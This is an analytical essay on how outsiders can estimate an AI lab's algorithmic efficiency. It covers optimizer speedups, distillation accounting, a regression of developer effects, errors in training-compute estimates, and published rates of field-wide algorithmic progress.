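Many papers have claimed that a new optimizer trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, yet most developers of large models kept using AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten alternatives against AdamW and found that several earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimizer could therefore show a 2x gain over the old recipe without being any better than AdamW.

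Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer separately, on models of up to about 500 million parameters and with different amounts of data. Using the same settings for all of them would have been unfair because some optimizers need very different settings. Lion, for example, works best with about six times as much weight decay as AdamW.

After this tuning, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones gave speedups of about 1.3x in small models but only 1.1x in a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Even the 1.1x may overstate the compute saved, because it is based on the amount of text a model needs. The best optimizers do up to 10% more work per training step, which could cancel most of the gain.

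The timing of the comparison also mattered. Developers lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which can change the ranking of the optimizers. A new method's lead halfway through a run is therefore weak evidence that it will finish ahead.

A later paper, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), disputes the finding that the gains fade in larger models. It adjusted the settings by a rule designed to keep them suitable as a model grows, and three of the new optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues had extrapolated their settings for the largest model from smaller ones, so imperfect settings could explain at least part of the decline they saw. A multiplier can thus come out too high if the old method is poorly tuned, or too low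 if the new one is.

Both studies found that 2x is too high for these optimizers, and an analyst could reasonably use 1.1x to 1.4x. Neither tested models much larger than a billion parameters, so the multiplier at the frontier is still unknown. Adoption by other labs is a rough check, because a developer about to pay for a huge training run has a strong reason to test a method fairly. The main exception to limited adoption that Wen and colleagues mention is Kimi K2, a large Chinese model whose developers used a version of Muon, one of the best performers in both studies.

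Weak baselines are an old problem. Researchers had claimed that LAMB, an optimizer for very large batches of data, beat Adam (the predecessor of AdamW) in training Google's language model BERT. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) retuned Adam and got better results than LAMB in the same number of steps.

The LSTM in Gundlach and colleagues' study might be a weak baseline too. When they switched off dropout, a standard technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, a small LSTM's loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9, a large improvement from changing one setting. They acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap with the Transformer or even change how the gap grows. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but very few have done the same for LSTMs.

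### Gains after pre-training

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pre-training, such as training it on human preferences or letting it practise on maths problems. It is usually meant to make the model better at tasks, so loss on ordinary text is a poor measure of its value. Analysts instead estimate how much more pre-training compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same benchmark score.

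In their 2023 survey, Davidson and colleagues estimated multipliers of 5x to 30x for many single techniques applied after pre-training, including better prompts and tool use. These estimates show how large such gains can look, but they are for models that are now several generations old, so an analyst shouldn't use them for a current lab.

The most important later example is the reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1-preview. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Anson Ho and Arden Berg, 2025) estimates that the step from conventional models to early reasoning models was worth roughly a 10x increase in pre-training compute. It bases this on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems. On OpenAI's list, 10x would be a gross multiplier, before any deduction for how quickly other labs copied the method.

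The figure is a multiplier on training compute, so it leaves out the cost of running the model. Gundlach and colleagues point out that reasoning models are much more expensive to run because they generate so much more text per answer. OpenAI partly replaced compute during training with compute during use, which may not matter for a question about capability but certainly matters for one about total cost.

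These estimates depend heavily on the benchmark, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute. The multiplier is then:

m = 10^(points gained from the innovation ÷ points gained from ten times the compute)

A hypothetical technique adds 10 points on each of two benchmarks. On the first, ten times more pre-training compute adds 20 points, so the technique is worth 10^0.5, or 3.2x. On the second, ten times more compute adds only 5 points, so the same improvement is worth 10^2, or 100x. The second multiplier is larger because extra pre-training compute raises the score on that benchmark so little, as with InstructGPT.

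If a third benchmark is added on which the technique makes no difference, for a multiplier of 1x, the ordinary average of the three is 35x, almost entirely because of the 100x. Averaging the logarithms gives a more sensible 6.8x, but the result still depends on which benchmarks the analyst includes. Careful multi-step work improves scores on GPQA and MATH, so they probably favour reasoning models. A test of factual recall would probably give a much lower multiplier. The best practice is to report the benchmarks separately before averaging them, and to choose them before seeing which ones give the lab a high multiplier.

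The calculation should also include post-training compute. Wen and colleagues note that pre-training made up more than 95% of the training cost of DeepSeek-V3, and that the reinforcement learning for R1 cost comparatively little. Leaving out the reinforcement learning compute would hardly change R1's multiplier. But if a lab spends as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, and the result matches an ordinary model with ten times the pre-training compute, the multiplier is 5x, not 10x, because the lab has doubled its total compute.

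### Innovations that overlap

After measuring the innovations one by one, the analyst will want a total, but multiplying the results is safe only for independent innovations.

Suppose that 8 of every 12 documents in a training set are useless for training the model. Each of two filters, used alone, removes 6 of the useless documents, which halves the compute needed and gives the filter a multiplier of 2x. But 4 of the documents they remove are the same, so together the filters remove 8. That leaves 4 of the original 12 documents, so the combined multiplier is 3x, not the 4x you would get by multiplying the two.

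If different labs invented the two filters, each lab's credit depends on which filter the analyst counts first. The first gets 2x and the second gets 1.5x. When there is no good reason to put one first, the fair solution is to divide the logarithm of the 3x total equally, which gives each lab about 1.7x.

The measured multipliers depend on whether the experiment adds innovations or removes them. Adding each filter alone to the unfiltered data gives 2x and 2x, which multiply to 4x. Starting with both filters and removing one at a time gives 1.5x and 1.5x, which multiply to 2.25x. The true total lies between the two products. For innovations that depend on each other, like the parts of the Model T, the errors are reversed, and multiplying the values measured by removal overstates the total.

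That seems to have happened when Gundlach and colleagues removed components from their modern Transformer. The individual values for the changes since 2017 multiplied to 3.55x, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33x better than the retro version. These changes account for nearly all of the mismatch in their comparison with the LSTM, where the product was also much too high. The size of the effect is uncertain because the 1.33x comes from the fitted curves, while individual training runs gave 2.7x, which is much closer to the product.

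In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, the innovations hardly interfered with each other. The separate values for layer normalisation, rotary encoding and Flash Attention multiply to 3.65x in the smaller model, against a measured total of 3.48x, and to 1.92x in the larger one, against 1.80x. So analysts can't apply one standard discount for overlap to every list.

Measuring the whole package is better. For two innovations, this takes four versions of the model: one with neither, one with each, and one with both. For ten innovations, testing every combination would take 1,024 versions, which is too expensive. Gundlach and colleagues instead measured the complete set of changes, then scaled down the logarithms of the individual multipliers until they added up to the logarithm of the measured total. This gets the total right, but the division between innovations is still approximate.

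### Counting the teacher in distillation

Distillation can greatly inflate a multiplier. Suppose a lab trained a teacher with 10^25 FLOP and then a student with 10^23, and that matching the student by ordinary training would take 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting only the student's compute gives a multiplier of 20x. Adding all of the teacher's compute gives 0.2x, which makes distillation look much less efficient than ordinary training.

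Neither figure suits every purpose. If the teacher already exists, 20x is the saving on one more small model, ignoring the compute needed to generate the teacher's outputs. If the lab built the teacher for several uses, it makes sense to count a share of the teacher's training compute toward the student. With a twentieth included, the student's total is 6 × 10^23 FLOP and the multiplier is 3.3x. The result depends almost entirely on the share chosen, so the analyst should state it with the estimate.

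If a rival built the teacher, the 20x doesn't belong on the list of the lab's own innovations, because much of the saving comes from compute the rival spent on the teacher. If the lab has invented a better way to distil, the analyst can measure the improvement by comparing the new method with ordinary distillation from the same teacher. A method that trains an equally good student with 5 × 10^22 FLOP instead of 10^23 has a multiplier of 2x on the student's training compute, and the teacher's training compute no longer affects the comparison.

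## Estimating a lab's overall efficiency from its released models

Outsiders can't run ablation experiments on a lab's secret methods, but they can compare the public test scores of its released models, which reflect every method the lab used. If its models regularly beat rivals of the same age and training compute, the lab has some advantage, even if nobody outside can identify the source. A regression over many models estimates the average size of that advantage. The estimate includes the effect of unpublished innovations, and the analyst doesn't have to correct for overlap between methods because the regression compares finished models. However, the regression requires each model's training compute, which secretive labs usually hide too.

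### The regression and its multipliers

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson took this approach with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most are open models from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and are corrected for lucky guesses. The study leaves out reasoning models such as o1 because they use a lot of extra compute while answering, which the data don't record.

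Percentage scores can't rise above 100%, so they flatten out for the best models. The researchers therefore convert each score to log-odds, the natural logarithm of y/(1 − y), where y is the corrected score. A score of 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1 and 88% becomes 2. They then fit this equation:

log-odds = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The compute slope, β, is the gain in log-odds from ten times as much compute. The period effect is the gain made by developers in general from one release period to another. The developer effect is a lab's average advantage after allowing for compute and period, and the model effect is what remains for an individual model.

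To convert a developer effect into a compute multiplier M, we ask how much more compute a lab without the advantage would need to get the same score. Multiplying compute by M raises the log-odds by β × log₁₀ M. Setting this equal to the developer effect and solving for M gives:

M = 10^(developer effect / β)

In the full sample, β is 0.789 and DeepSeek's developer effect is 0.282. Dividing gives 0.357, and 10^0.357 is 2.3, so DeepSeek's multiplier is 2.3x. The same calculation works for the other labs:

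| Developer | Developer effect | Standard error | Multiplier over small developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 60.5x |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13x |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10x |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 8.7x |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6.2x |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 4.8x |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3x |

Mertens and colleagues state the multipliers for DeepSeek and Microsoft. The others are arithmetic from their coefficients, as are the comparisons between labs below.

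All these multipliers are relative to a group of small developers, many of them non-profit, so Anthropic's 8.7x is little help in placing it among leading labs. To compare two labs, the analyst subtracts one lab's developer effect from the other's and divides the result by the slope. For Anthropic and OpenAI, (0.740 − 0.805) / 0.789 is −0.082, which gives a multiplier of 0.83x, meaning Anthropic would need about 1.2 times OpenAI's compute to get the same score.

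The researchers also ran the regression on only the 61 larger models from major developers. Anthropic's effect there is 2.612, OpenAI's is 2.726 and the slope is 0.467, so Anthropic's multiplier relative to OpenAI falls to 0.57x. Part of the change comes from the flatter slope, because closing the same gap takes more compute when extra compute raises scores less.

### How precise the multipliers are

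Anthropic's estimated developer effect is 0.740 with a standard error of 0.663, which gives a 95% interval of −0.56 to 2.04. If we hold the slope fixed at 0.789, that interval corresponds to a compute multiplier between about 0.2x and 380x. The range includes 1x, so we can't tell from this evidence whether Anthropic uses compute more efficiently than small developers do.

The interval is probably so wide because Anthropic's models are far larger than those of small developers. To compare the two groups, the regression has to subtract the benefit of the extra compute, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the developer effect. OpenAI and xAI have the same problem. Microsoft, which has many small models in the data, has a much smaller standard error.

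An error in the slope would move the estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI in the same direction, so most of it should cancel when we compare the two labs. But that comparison is also weakened by how much models from the same lab differ in efficiency. Mertens and colleagues find that, after allowing for compute and release period, a major developer's model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th. They suggest experimentation, specialisation and differences in fine-tuning as possible reasons.

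If the model effects follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, a 41-fold gap corresponds roughly to a standard deviation of 4.3x. For a lab with four models, the standard error of the average is then about 2.1x. A comparison between two such labs has a 95% range of about sevenfold in either direction, so the 0.83x for Anthropic against OpenAI could be as low as 0.1x or as high as 6x. Four models is only an illustration, but closed labs do have few models in the data. A company normally needed more than three models to get its own developer effect, but the researchers exempted OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI because their models are well known.

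The choice of test changes the results too. When the researchers repeated the analysis with difficult competition mathematics problems, the 41-fold gap between models grew to 186-fold. They suspect some developers had deliberately worked on mathematics. Their main results would likewise favour a lab that focused on questions like those in MMLU-Pro over one that, like Anthropic, focused on coding agents.

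A developer effect is a single average for the whole period. If a lab became much more efficient between 2023 and 2025, the improvement appears in its individual model effects. The data end in March 2025, so the estimates don't cover any lab's current efficiency. Excluding o1 also leaves out the training method behind OpenAI's reasoning models, which may be the company's most valuable innovation of those years.

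### Errors in training compute

An error in the recorded compute of a lab's models changes the lab's multiplier by nearly the same factor. Suppose we had recorded twice the true compute for every Anthropic model. Their scores would be the same, so the regression would attribute more of each score to compute and less to Anthropic. The developer effect would fall by 0.789 × log₁₀ 2, or 0.24, and the multiplier would fall from 8.7x to 4.3x. The multiplier wouldn't fall by exactly half, because the wrong figures would also change the slope slightly.

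If only one of a lab's models has the wrong figure, averaging reduces the effect of the error. An eightfold error in the figure for one of four models changes the lab's multiplier by a factor of about 1.7, the fourth root of eight.

The training compute estimate for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, may have an error of that size. Mertens and colleagues use 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^27. That is about eight times Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which was the largest training run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate as of September 2025.

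Evidence about OpenAI's hardware also suggests that the figure is too high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, or 86 million to 396 million chip-hours. It estimates 246 million chip-hours for Grok 4. If both companies got the same amount of computation from each chip-hour, GPT-4.5 used between 2 × 10^26 and 8 × 10^26 FLOP. At that rate, 4 × 10^27 FLOP would have taken about 2 billion chip-hours and cost $4 billion at a typical rental price of $2 an hour. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in total on research and training compute in 2024, and believes that most of this did not go to the final training runs of released models.

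These hardware figures are uncertain because Epoch AI relied on satellite images and vague public statements. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI also expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less to train than Grok 4, and such a small difference in cost doesn't fit with an eightfold difference in compute.

The error matters because GPT-4.5 is central to the study's best-known result, that training compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. To explain how the frontier advanced, the researchers compared GPT-4.5 with Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period. The difference in scores is 2.5 in log-odds. Of this, they attribute 0.7 to progress shared by all developers and 0.3 to the difference between the two companies. The remaining two columns depend on GPT-4.5's compute:

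| Assumed compute of GPT-4.5 | Contribution of extra compute | Contribution of model effects |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^27 FLOP (the study's figure) | +2.9 | −1.3 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (equal to Grok 4) | +2.2 | −0.6 |
| 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP (an older Epoch AI estimate) | +1.5 | +0.1 |

The first row is from the study, and the others redo the calculation with a different figure, keeping everything else the same. With the study's figure, extra compute explains more than all of the improvement, and GPT-4.5 looks very inefficient by OpenAI's standards. With the Grok 4 figure, about half of that apparent inefficiency disappears. With the lowest figure, compute explains only 60% of the improvement.

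If compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, a leading lab's developer effect is the small remainder after a large adjustment for compute. Even a modest error in that adjustment can be larger than the lab's true advantage.

### Estimates that assume the answer

The lowest figure in the table, for GPT-4.5, relies on compute that Epoch AI inferred from the model's benchmark scores, as it did for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The method is to fit a curve to models with known compute and read off how much compute usually goes with a given score. This is reasonable for estimating compute, but using the result to estimate efficiency is circular because the method already assumes that the model has typical efficiency.

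For example, suppose a lab trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, using methods that multiply its effective compute by 4. The model scores as well as an ordinary model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so an analyst who infers compute from the score records 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A regression of score on compute then gives the lab a multiplier of 1x instead of 4x, because the analyst has counted its better methods as extra compute.

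Epoch AI tested its method on models with known compute, and its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. One of the largest errors was for DeepSeek-V2, whose scores implied 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when its true compute was 1.0 × 10^24. Epoch AI describes such estimates as fairly speculative.

Mertens and colleagues took their figures for 16 models from LifeArchitect, a website run by the analyst Alan Thompson (not the Neil Thompson who co-wrote the study). Using these figures risks circularity too, because Alan Thompson (2026) says he estimates the size of closed models partly from benchmark scores, including scores on MMLU-Pro, the test used in the regression. He also uses prices, the chips available to the lab, comparisons with open models and information from insiders. This other evidence should reduce the circularity, but outsiders can't tell by how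 much.

His margins of error are also wide. When he lists a model at 2 trillion parameters, he considers 1 to 3 trillion realistic, and perhaps up to 4 trillion. For *GPT-5*, his site gives a range from about 300 billion to 3 trillion. To estimate the amount of training text, he starts from the parameter count and a typical ratio of text to parameters. Training compute is roughly 6 times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the pieces into which developers split text). If his parameter and token estimates are both twice too high, the compute estimate is four times too high.

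Thompson points out that his estimate of 3 trillion parameters for Grok 3 matched the figure xAI's chief executive later disclosed. The match is some evidence for his parameter counts, though he chose the example himself. It doesn't test his token counts or show how many parameters the model uses at once.

A newer method estimates a closed model's size from how many obscure facts the model can recall. Thompson reproduces results that Bojie Li of Pine AI published in April 2026. The 90% intervals span about a factor of nine, with GPT-5 at between 1.4 trillion and 12.1 trillion parameters. Thompson notes that a model with better training data may store more facts per parameter. The method would then overestimate the model's size, so it can also hide efficiency.

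### The rerun without the disputed estimates

Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the LifeArchitect figures are very uncertain, but they included them because the study would otherwise have left out important frontier models. As a check, they repeated the analysis without the 16 models, leaving 793. They report that the main patterns held and that compute was still the dominant source of progress at the frontier.

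The rerun is good evidence that the study's findings about open models don't depend on guesses about closed ones. Some developers of open models appear to use compute better than others, and individual models vary a great deal. But the rerun can't confirm a closed lab's multiplier, because it leaves out the data used to calculate that multiplier. The researchers say LifeArchitect was the only source they knew of for the large proprietary models that lacked published figures. Without its estimates, little data remains for calculating Anthropic's multiplier.

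The finding about the frontier isn't secure either. The researchers assign 10^25.8 FLOP to DeepSeek-V3, the best model in the rerun. That matches 6 × 671 billion parameters × the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek reported. But V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so most of those operations never took place. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. That is about a sixteenth of the researchers' figure for V3.

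With Epoch AI's figure and the same slope, extra compute would contribute about 0.6 to V3's log-odds advantage over Llama 2, instead of 1.5. The full advantage is about 1.8, so compute would explain a third of it rather than most of it. Correcting the figures for the other mixture-of-experts models would also change the slope, so the true share is unclear. The published breakdown for the rerun also contains a mistake. Its total is 2.5, the same as for GPT-4.5, but the listed contributions add up to 1.2.

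The parameter count may also explain why DeepSeek, a lab famous for efficiency, has the lowest multiplier in the table. If every DeepSeek model had a 16-fold error, the corrected multiplier would be 36x rather than 2.3x. The real correction is probably smaller, because some of DeepSeek's earlier models used all their parameters for every token. Analysts can correct the error for DeepSeek because it publishes both parameter counts, but outsiders don't have the numbers to do this for a closed lab's mixture-of-experts model.

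xAI's high position is doubtful as well. The regression places it above OpenAI and Anthropic, but Epoch AI considers Grok 3 and Grok 4 probably inefficient for their size. Recording too little compute for xAI's models would produce this kind of disagreement.

### What a developer effect contains

Even with perfect data, a developer effect wouldn't measure how inventive a lab is. Mertens and colleagues define it to include good datasets, fine-tuning strategies, teacher models and skilled engineering. A lab gets the same developer effect whether it invented a better way to filter text, paid a supplier for expert-written answers, or trained its model on the outputs of another developer's model.

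Microsoft's 60.5x is almost six times OpenAI's multiplier, but that doesn't mean its methods were almost six times as good. Microsoft's best-known models in this period were the small Phi models, which it trained partly on text generated by larger models, including OpenAI's. Producing and selecting that text took skill, but the regression doesn't count the compute that went into the models that wrote it.

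Distillation alone can create differences of this kind. Epoch AI studied the smaller Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. This training used only about 4 billion tokens of R1's output, but it cut the pre-training compute needed several-fold on GPQA, the science test, and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. Epoch AI guesses that the saving is several-fold across a broad range of tasks, though it calls the evidence patchy. That would be as large as most of the gaps between labs in the table above.

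The developer effect also includes gains from public methods. A lab that quickly adopts every useful published technique will do better than small developers who lack the staff to keep up, even if it never invents anything. Once other developers use a lab's own methods, the benefit moves into the period effect, which the regression assigns to all developers. The period effect for the final period converts to a compute multiplier of 7.5x relative to the first, although developers' choices about which models to release can bias such field-wide figures.

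A developer effect therefore measures relative efficiency, and an analyst who wants to isolate the contribution of a lab's own innovations has to remove the other factors. Excluding models known to be distilled helps, as does comparing labs that spend similar amounts on data. Much of this information is missing for closed labs, so the share that comes from invention has to be estimated as a range.

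### Labs' claims about their own models

A lab knows exactly how much compute it used, so its own figures could avoid most of these problems. Meta gave such a figure in *Introducing Muse Spark*, published on 8 April 2026 with the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs. Meta claimed that, after nine months of rebuilding its pre-training methods, it could match its earlier Llama 4 Maverick model with "over an order of magnitude less compute". This would be a multiplier of more than 10x for the combined changes to architecture, optimisation and data.

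Meta trained a series of small models, fitted a scaling law and compared the FLOP its old and new recipes needed to reach a given performance level. This is a sound approach, and measuring the whole recipe at once avoids the problem of overlap between innovations. But the announcement doesn't give the compute totals or explain how carefully Meta tuned the old recipe. The multiplier could also be quite different at the scale of the final model if the two recipes improve at different rates.

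The 10x figure is hard to interpret because it uses Maverick as the reference. Maverick came out in April 2025, so the 10x includes a year of progress that other labs were also making. Epoch AI notes that Meta trained some Llama 4 models alongside a much larger one. If Meta counted some of the larger model's compute toward Maverick's, the new recipe would look more efficient by comparison. The claim also covers only pre-training, so it leaves out any gains from reinforcement learning.

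Meta adds that the new recipe is significantly more efficient than "the leading base models available for comparison". A base model has finished pre-training but not post-training. OpenAI and Anthropic don't normally release their base models, so the comparison probably doesn't include those models.

OpenAI made a less detailed claim about GPT-4.5. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It’s OpenAI’s Biggest Bet Yet*, the original system card (a document describing a model's abilities and risks) mentioned a "10x efficiency improvement", a phrase OpenAI later removed. The author wondered how a model could be ten times more efficient yet cost customers at least ten times as much. Both could be true if the improvement was in training and the model was very large, but it is unclear from the phrase alone which kind of efficiency OpenAI meant.

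Outsiders can't check Meta's claim by putting Muse Spark into a regression, because they can't calculate its training compute. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. DeepSeek published enough about V3 for anyone to calculate its training compute as 6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

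To make its claim verifiable, Meta would have to publish the compute and performance of every small model under both recipes, the settings it tried for each, and the test it used to compare them. Releasing the small models would let other researchers repeat the measurements. Outsiders would also need Muse Spark's active parameters and training tokens to check whether the full-size model performed as predicted from the small ones, and Meta would have to report the compute of any teacher models. To keep these details private, Meta could give them to an independent auditor who publishes only the multiplier and the scale at which it holds.

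## Assigning the lab a share of field-wide algorithmic progress

An outsider without a full list of a lab's innovations or reliable compute figures for its models can still estimate a gross multiplier from the top down, by crediting the lab with a share of the whole field's algorithmic progress. The field-wide rate, A, is the factor by which algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute each year across all labs. The lab share, s, is the fraction of that progress, measured in logarithms, that the analyst credits to the lab. Researchers disagree widely about A, and s is even harder to estimate.

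### Estimates of the field-wide rate

The standard reference is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It fitted a scaling law in which parameters and training data become steadily more effective every year, and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given prediction error halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7x improvement a year, which most people round to 3x.

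The original 95% interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or about 1.8x to 6.3x a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a matching range of 2–6x, taken from a 2024 study. But Epoch AI now lists a later calculation with updated data, which widened the interval to 1.5x to 64x.

Two estimates from 2025 start from the most capable models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines scores from 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. It uses three families of Llama models to estimate how much capability extra compute buys, then attributes the rest of the frontier's rise to better methods, which gives 6x a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used time horizons, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time.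 They calculated how fast effective compute must have grown to explain the rise in time horizons, subtracted the growth in actual training compute, and got 3.5x a year.

Aaron Scher estimated progress more directly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of about a dozen scores on a benchmark index, he found the models that had reached it with the least compute so far and measured how quickly that minimum fell. The median rate was 16x a year, and an average weighted by his confidence in each score was 57x.

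| Estimate | Period | Method | Rate per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Scaling law fitted to prediction errors | 3x | 1.5x–64x (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | To 2025 | Frontier capability minus the effect of compute | 6x | 1x–50x (across model families) |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Least compute that reaches a fixed score | 16x (median) | 2x–200x (80%, around his overall guess of 20x) |
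| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | Time horizons minus the effect of compute | 3.5x | 1.9x–37x (95%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, earlier version | From 2012 | Old and new designs retrained, then extrapolated | 2.23x | None given |
| Amodei | January 2025 | Guess by the head of a lab | 4x | None given |
| Anson Ho, Epoch AI | 2026 | Judgement after reviewing the literature | 10x | 2x–50x (80%) |

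The 2.23x follows from the superseded total for 2025. The current total of 3,360x by 2023 works out at about 2.1x a year.

Averaging the seven rows would count some evidence more than once. Anson Ho co-wrote two of the studies he reviewed, and several estimates use the same Epoch AI data on training compute. His own figure is higher than most because he tries to include post-training, for which there is little public data. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and is more confident of "several times per year" than of any particular number.

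A newer pooled estimate, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), is lower, at about 2.5x a year. It combines four rates, with half the weight on the falling cost of running models, which suits that paper's question but is the wrong quantity for training compute. The other three rates average about 1.9x. One of them is for image recognition, and another excludes, by design, every gain that depends on scale.

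### Catching up and moving the frontier

Some of these estimates measure how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an old capability falls. Scher calls this catch-up progress and distinguishes it from frontier progress, the amount by which improved methods raise the highest capability for a given growth in compute. Catch-up can be faster because developers can use a frontier model to generate training data for smaller ones, and because everyone else learns from its release that the capability is possible.

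Anson Ho describes a related ambiguity in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*. A compute multiplier is how much more compute the algorithms of 2020, for example, would need to match those of 2024, while a catch-up rate is based on how much less compute the algorithms of 2024 would need to match those of 2020. These two ratios differ if an innovation's benefit depends on scale.

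Estimating a lab's contribution to the frontier requires a rate of progress at the frontier. The 6x and 3.5x come closest, because both follow the most capable models at each date, and the 6x also excludes distilled models. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to frontier amounts of compute, though they measure progress against the LSTM. Amodei's guess is also a frontier rate, because he was describing how the curve shifts for companies like his own. The 3x comes from fitting one rate to models of all sizes, and Anson Ho's 10x draws on evidence of both frontier and catch-up progress. Scher's 16x is purely a catch-up rate, and an analyst who used it for A would credit labs with savings from distillation that did not advance the frontier.

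Catch-up rates also depend on the capability level chosen. Scher's ranged from 2x a year at one score to 30,000x at another. A commenter suspected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 had inflated the results because they used a lot of compute for their performance. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The commenter withdrew the claim that these models drove the result, but still thought the method was too sensitive to trust. In image recognition, Epoch AI found that the estimated rate could vary about tenfold depending on the difficulty of the target.

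In the most extreme case, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Most of that fivefold gap between OpenAI and xAI presumably already existed when Grok 4 came out. Treating it as one month of progress would imply a yearly efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times.

### When labs choose compute to suit their methods

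Differences between labs can distort the more elaborate statistical estimates too. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that Ho and colleagues assume every lab has equally good methods at a given date. Under that assumption, Anthropic couldn't have better algorithms than xAI in the same year.

To separate the effect of better methods from that of extra data or compute, a statistical model has to estimate how much the extra data or compute helps by itself. The estimate comes partly from comparing AI models of similar age that used different amounts. But labs choose those amounts after seeing in small experiments how good their methods are, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data or compute.

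If the labs with the best methods also use the most data, their models do well for both reasons. The regression includes data but not the quality of each lab's methods, so it overestimates the effect of data. It then attributes too much of the improvement since 2012 to larger datasets, and the estimate of A is too low. The bias reverses if a lab with excellent methods decides that a modest training run is enough to beat its rivals, which use enormous runs to compensate for weaker methods. Extra data then appears to have little effect, so the regression attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time, and the estimate of A is too high.

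Whitfill simulated the size of this effect using the dataset sizes and dates from the original study. In the simulation, the true improvement in data efficiency was 1.57x a year. The regression estimated 1.18x when the correlation between the quality of methods and the amount of data was 0.5, and 2.5x when it was −0.5. These figures are converted from the logarithmic rates in the paper. The exact errors depend on how much the simulated labs differ, which is a guess.

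Some evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues overestimated the rate of algorithmic progress. In the scaling law, an exponent describes how quickly loss falls as data grows. They estimated it at about 0.04, but controlled experiments put it at about 0.37. If selection explains the whole gap, the logarithm of their rate is about nine times too high, and the rate would fall from 2.7x a year to about 1.12x. Whitfill calls this a first-pass calculation, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their data.

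The 6x and 3.5x estimates avoid part of the problem because they measure the effect of compute within families of models that share a training recipe. But they rely on very few families. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the Llama 2 family implies 4x progress a year and the Llama 3.1 family implies 20x, and the researchers don't know why the two differ. Selection can still affect which labs' models reach the frontier and so enter the trend.

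### How much of the progress is data?

At 10x a year, methods would have improved about a millionfold between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. Anson Ho finds it hard to believe that algorithms alone improved this much, because the two models' designs are not that different. He thinks most of the gain may come from better data, and that some comes from old innovations becoming more valuable as training runs grow.

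His case for data draws on Beren Millidge, who argues that developers have replaced raw web text with heavily filtered and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. Companies also pay a lot for data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. Distillation can save even more compute than filtering. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Patel and Han's small experiments also suggest that data matters, since newer data helped more than newer recipes. But Epoch AI notes that some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find very fast progress, so data may not explain all of it.

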